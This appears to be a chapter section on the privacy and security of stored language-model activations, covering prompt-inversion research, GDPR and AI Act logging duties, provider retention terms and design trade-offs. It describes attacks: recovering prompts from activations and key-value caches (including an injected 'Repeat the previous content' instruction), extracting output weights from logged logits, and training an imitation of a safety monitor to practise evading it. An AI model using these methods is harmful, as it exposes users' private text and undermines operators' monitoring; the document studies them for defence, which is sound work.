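As the information argument showed, activations add nothing to the text and the weights. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove something close to the converse, which is that activations lose nothing either. Write r(s; θ) for the final activation at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. Then, with probability one,

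if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Mathematicians call such a function *injective*. The proof has four steps.

1. For two different prompts, let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². The prompts share an activation only for weights that make h zero.
2. The operations in a transformer are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic). It follows that h is zero either for all weights or only on a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper.
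3. It isn't zero for all weights, because one can choose weights by hand that give the two prompts different activations.
4. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. Gradient descent can stretch and bend the range of possible weights but can't squeeze it into such a set.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but real models round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. Rounding seems to matter little in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* also sketches how to extend the proof to a model's output probabilities, so a complete log of those probabilities may be sensitive too.

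Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt one token at a time. It needs the model's weights and every token's activation at one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs each candidate through the model and finds that a matches the first stored vector. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c", and finds that "a b" matches the second. With real vocabularies, SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, and it found each token after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

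Recovery is slow but feasible for a chosen target. SIPIT took an average of 549 seconds to recover ten tokens from a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, a 1,000-token conversation would take about 15 hours on one accelerator.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower search on GPT-2. It recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its errors were in common function words. An attacker can check the result without seeing the original text, because running the correct text through the model reproduces the stored activations.

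### Longer prompts and unknown weights

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, studied longer prompts and larger models. One of their imagined attackers is a safety auditor who has permission to read activations and secretly stores them. They mostly attacked the middle layer, which many probes also read. From Llama-3-8B's activations they recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt, with a token overlap (F1) of 87 out of 100. The errors were often near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

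They also attacked models whose weights they didn't have. To do this, the attacker must be able to run other texts through the target and see the resulting activations, and then train a separate model to translate activations into text.

| Study | Model | Text | Weights needed? | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 20 tokens | Yes | Every token |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 10 tokens | Yes | Every token |
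| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small | 10 tokens | Yes | 97.5% of prompts exactly |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Long mental-health prompts | Yes | Overlap of 98 with the best settings |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Long mental-health prompts | Yes | Overlap of 88 |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Short instructions | No | 61% of prompts exactly |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Long mental-health prompts | No | Overlap of 91 |
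| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Long coding prompts | No | Overlap of 60 |

A thief who has only a closed model's activation files, and can't run text through the model, would find it much harder to recover the transcript than the operator would, because the operator owns the weights. As long as the operator keeps every token's activations from one layer, deleting the transcript does little to protect users from the operator itself, a dishonest employee or a court order.

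Storing activations for fewer tokens helps protect privacy in practice. In theory the last token's activation identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not give an efficient way to recover the prompt from it and leave that to future work. Saved key-value caches need as much care as activations, because text can be recovered from them too. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to do this, including adding an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" and letting the model continue.

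Probe scores reveal much less, unless the log has a precise score for every token. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, and a four-byte score has 32. Someone with the weights and the probe could therefore run a search like SIPIT's and keep the candidates whose scores match the log. Rounding differences would leave several candidates at each position, but most would make no sense in context. This attack is inferred from the arithmetic and has not been tested. A single score per conversation, rounded to one of ten levels, carries at most 3.3 bits, which is far too few to reconstruct a text.

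### Traits that users never stated

Activations can also reveal things about users that they never wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) mentioned a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests this more directly. Qwen3-8B was asked for the age group of a blog's author or the native language of an essay's writer, given either the text or natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of four to eight activations from random points in the text. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. Its activations apparently contained more information about the writer than it could or would report from the text.

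Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate from the text alone. A capable reader could find the traits in the transcripts, so deleting only the activations wouldn't hide them. Activations do reduce the compute needed to detect traits, since a probe for native language could run on every conversation using almost none.

Because NLA descriptions are often wrong about details, a stored one could also attach a false occupation or nationality to a real person.

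### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Activations and scores stored under a user's account meet that definition even if nobody can turn them back into text. Whether the text can be recovered matters more when the operator has removed the account details, because the text may still name the person.

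Three principles in the GDPR's Article 5 bear most directly on telemetry:

- *Purpose limitation*: a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways.
- *Data minimisation*: it may process only what those purposes require.
- *Storage limitation*: it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.

Scoring activations and discarding them fits these principles fairly easily. Storing every activation in case somebody later thinks of a useful probe is harder to reconcile with them, because the archive is mainly valuable for uses nobody has identified yet. A company could more easily defend keeping activations for 30 days to investigate confirmed attacks. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to justify its own limit.

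Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions. A company that deleted a chat on request but kept the activations from it would probably not have complied. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should carry the same obligations as the prompts that produced them. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerned training data, not the activations a user's prompt produces.

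The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly. A probe for signs of self-harm would probably produce health data, even if it were meant to help the user.

### The AI Act's logging rules

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. The main rule, Article 12, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring after the system is on the market. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match.

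According to the text in activemind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep these logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* describes the same minimum for organisations that use such systems.

None of these rules mentions activations, and neither the AI Act's logging articles nor the GDPR requires anyone to record them. If a provider ran a probe on a high-risk system, the probe's alarms might well count as events to log, since they help identify risks. Raw activations are harder to describe as events. A provider also only has to keep logs under its control, so a recruitment company that uses a closed model through an interface couldn't be expected to keep activations it never receives.

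The duties don't apply yet because a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

The same amendments, published on EUR-Lex, could affect telemetry sooner or more broadly. They put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This would include a developer's chatbot built on its own model, whether or not it is high-risk. The AI Office can order operators to retain all data it considers necessary to assess compliance, and its inspectors can copy records. If a company already stores activations, such an order might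 prevent it from deleting them on schedule. It is less clear whether the power to make a company "retain" data could also be used to make it start recording activations. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems by September 2, 2027, which may clarify what those systems should record.

### Retention terms and stored scores

According to its *Abuse monitoring* policy for the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and outputs for 55 days to detect violations. Authorised employees may read content that automated systems flag.

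In 2025, OpenAI kept its equivalent logs for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers could have their content excluded. Anthropic's consumer policy that year allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety classification scores for up to seven, so it could keep a score for years after deleting the conversation. Either company may have changed its terms since then.

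Google's list of retained data includes neither activations nor scores, so a narrow reading would leave both outside the 55-day limit. Google also promises in the policy not to train any machine learning model on data logged for abuse monitoring. A probe is a machine learning model, so if activations count as logged data, Google couldn't use them to train its next probe.

*Zero-retention* contracts, under which a provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and answers, leave a similar gap. Such a contract allows the provider to score activations in memory and then discard them, but whether it allows the provider to store the scores is less clear. The provider could call a score metadata about the service, while a hospital might see "high risk of self-harm, 14:32" as exactly the kind of information the provider had agreed not to keep. A contract that covers "data derived from prompts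 and outputs" would settle the question, and customers who care about this should ask for that wording.

A court can also override a company's retention period. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, though the order didn't cover customers with zero-retention agreements. A court can't order a company to preserve activations that it discarded within milliseconds.

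### What each design gives up

An operator can limit what it keeps in several ways, each of which rules out some kind of investigation.

| Design | What remains | Investigation it makes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | One rounded score per conversation for each probe | Testing for a property that no probe was scoring |
| Aggregate counts | Alarms per day or per region | Tracing an incident to an account or conversation |
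| Short encrypted buffer | All activations for a few minutes or hours | Examining an incident that somebody reports the next day |
| Storage only after an alarm | Activations from flagged conversations | Finding out what the monitor missed |
| Restricted access | Any of the above, with approval for each use | Open-ended searches across all users, if every request must name a case |

Aggregate counts protect people's privacy only when the group is large. If a business customer has two employees who use the service, a report of one alarm on Tuesday nearly identifies the person who triggered it. Operators can avoid this by withholding counts for small groups.

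Encryption protects a buffer against someone who steals the disk, and deleting the key makes every copy unreadable at once. But encryption doesn't protect users from an operator that still has the key. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, reports that a reversible scrambling scheme called KV-Cloak reduced text recovery from key-value caches to random noise with little loss of accuracy, but whoever can undo the scrambling can still recover the text.

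If exchanges are stored only after a monitor raises an alarm, nearly everything in the archive would still come from innocent users, because most alarms are false when harm is rare. Waiting for a second monitor to agree would cut the number stored from 55,000 exchanges per million to 500, at the rates in Anthropic's live trial.

Restricted access keeps the most evidence but depends most on trust. The operator could also mask personal details before anyone reads a record, but it shouldn't rely on a probe alone to do this, because model updates damaged probes for personal information more than other probes.

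The operator could also make the activations less revealing. Dong and colleagues tried coarser rounding, random deletions and added noise, but couldn't stop their attacks without making the model much less useful. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, trained representations to contain less information about the prompt, which reduced attack success by up to 35%. In both cases the model still had to finish its answer from the altered activations. Archived activations are easier to protect, because only probes will read them. The operator could add noise to the stored copy without changing the live computation, provided it first tested how much noise its probes could tolerate.

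An operator with no special requirements could keep one rounded score per conversation, hold activations briefly in an encrypted buffer, and store them for longer only after a second monitor confirms an alarm. These retained activations should expire no later than the transcript.

### How logs could help someone copy a model

Activation logs also contain information about the model that could help a competitor copy it. Companies already worry about *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. A transcript contains only the chosen token at each position. In the 70-billion-parameter example, logging one layer's activations would add 8,192 numbers per token, giving the competitor a much more detailed target to imitate.

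Some logs would even let a thief calculate weights directly. The last step of the model computes

logits = W·h

where h is the activation entering that step and W is a matrix of weights. If the log has both h and all the logits for 8,192 tokens with linearly independent activations, the thief can solve for W, apart from rounding error. With a vocabulary of 128,000, W has about 1.05 billion entries, or 1.5% of the model, and a few long conversations would supply enough tokens. The other layers aren't linear, so they would take training rather than algebra. But a log with the activations before and after a layer would provide examples of exactly what that layer does.

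Dong and colleagues used a similar method to recover prompts. They used activations to identify which public model a target came from, then trained that model to match the target's activations on about 9,500 general texts. On coding prompts, attacking through this copy instead of the original public model raised token overlap from 19 to 30 for a medical version of Llama-3, but only from 16 to 17 for Llama-3.1. They measured text recovery, not the copies' capabilities, so this is only indirect evidence about model theft.

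Storing a single layer and leaving out the logits removes the easiest of these attacks. Score logs create a different risk, because someone who obtains both the scores and the matching text can train an imitation of the monitor and practise evading it in private. An operator should therefore store scores, transcripts and probe weights in separate systems with separate permissions.

### Monitoring every private conversation

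Supporters of activation monitoring can argue that it reduces how much private text people read. If a service handles a million conversations a day and ten of them are harmful, staff who read a random 1% would see 10,000 private conversations a day and find a harmful one only about one day in ten. A probe followed by a second monitor could check all the traffic and show staff a few hundred conversations, with a much better chance that some are harmful. The probe itself outputs only a number, without any of the private details in the conversation.

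Opponents can reply that people used to be protected from this kind of monitoring because having a language model read every transcript is expensive. A thousand linear probes on the 70-billion-parameter model would add about 0.01% to its computation. An operator that already scores every conversation for cyberattacks could add probes for political opinions, pregnancy or plans to organise a union, and users would have no way to notice. A government could demand the same thing. Deleting activations promptly wouldn't prevent this, because live scoring doesn't need stored activations. People who suspect such monitoring might also stop asking about an illness or a legal problem.

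Security researchers, novelists and people in distress use alarming words for ordinary reasons, so they would trigger more false alarms, and staff would read their conversations more often than other people's.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether probes replace human reading of conversations or add to it, and on who decides what the probes look for. The case for monitoring is much stronger when the probes look for a short, public list of serious harms than when the company can extend the list in secret. Outside assessors with access to the serving code could check that the probes in use match the published list. Companies could also publish how many conversations their staff read each month, before and after introducing probes.
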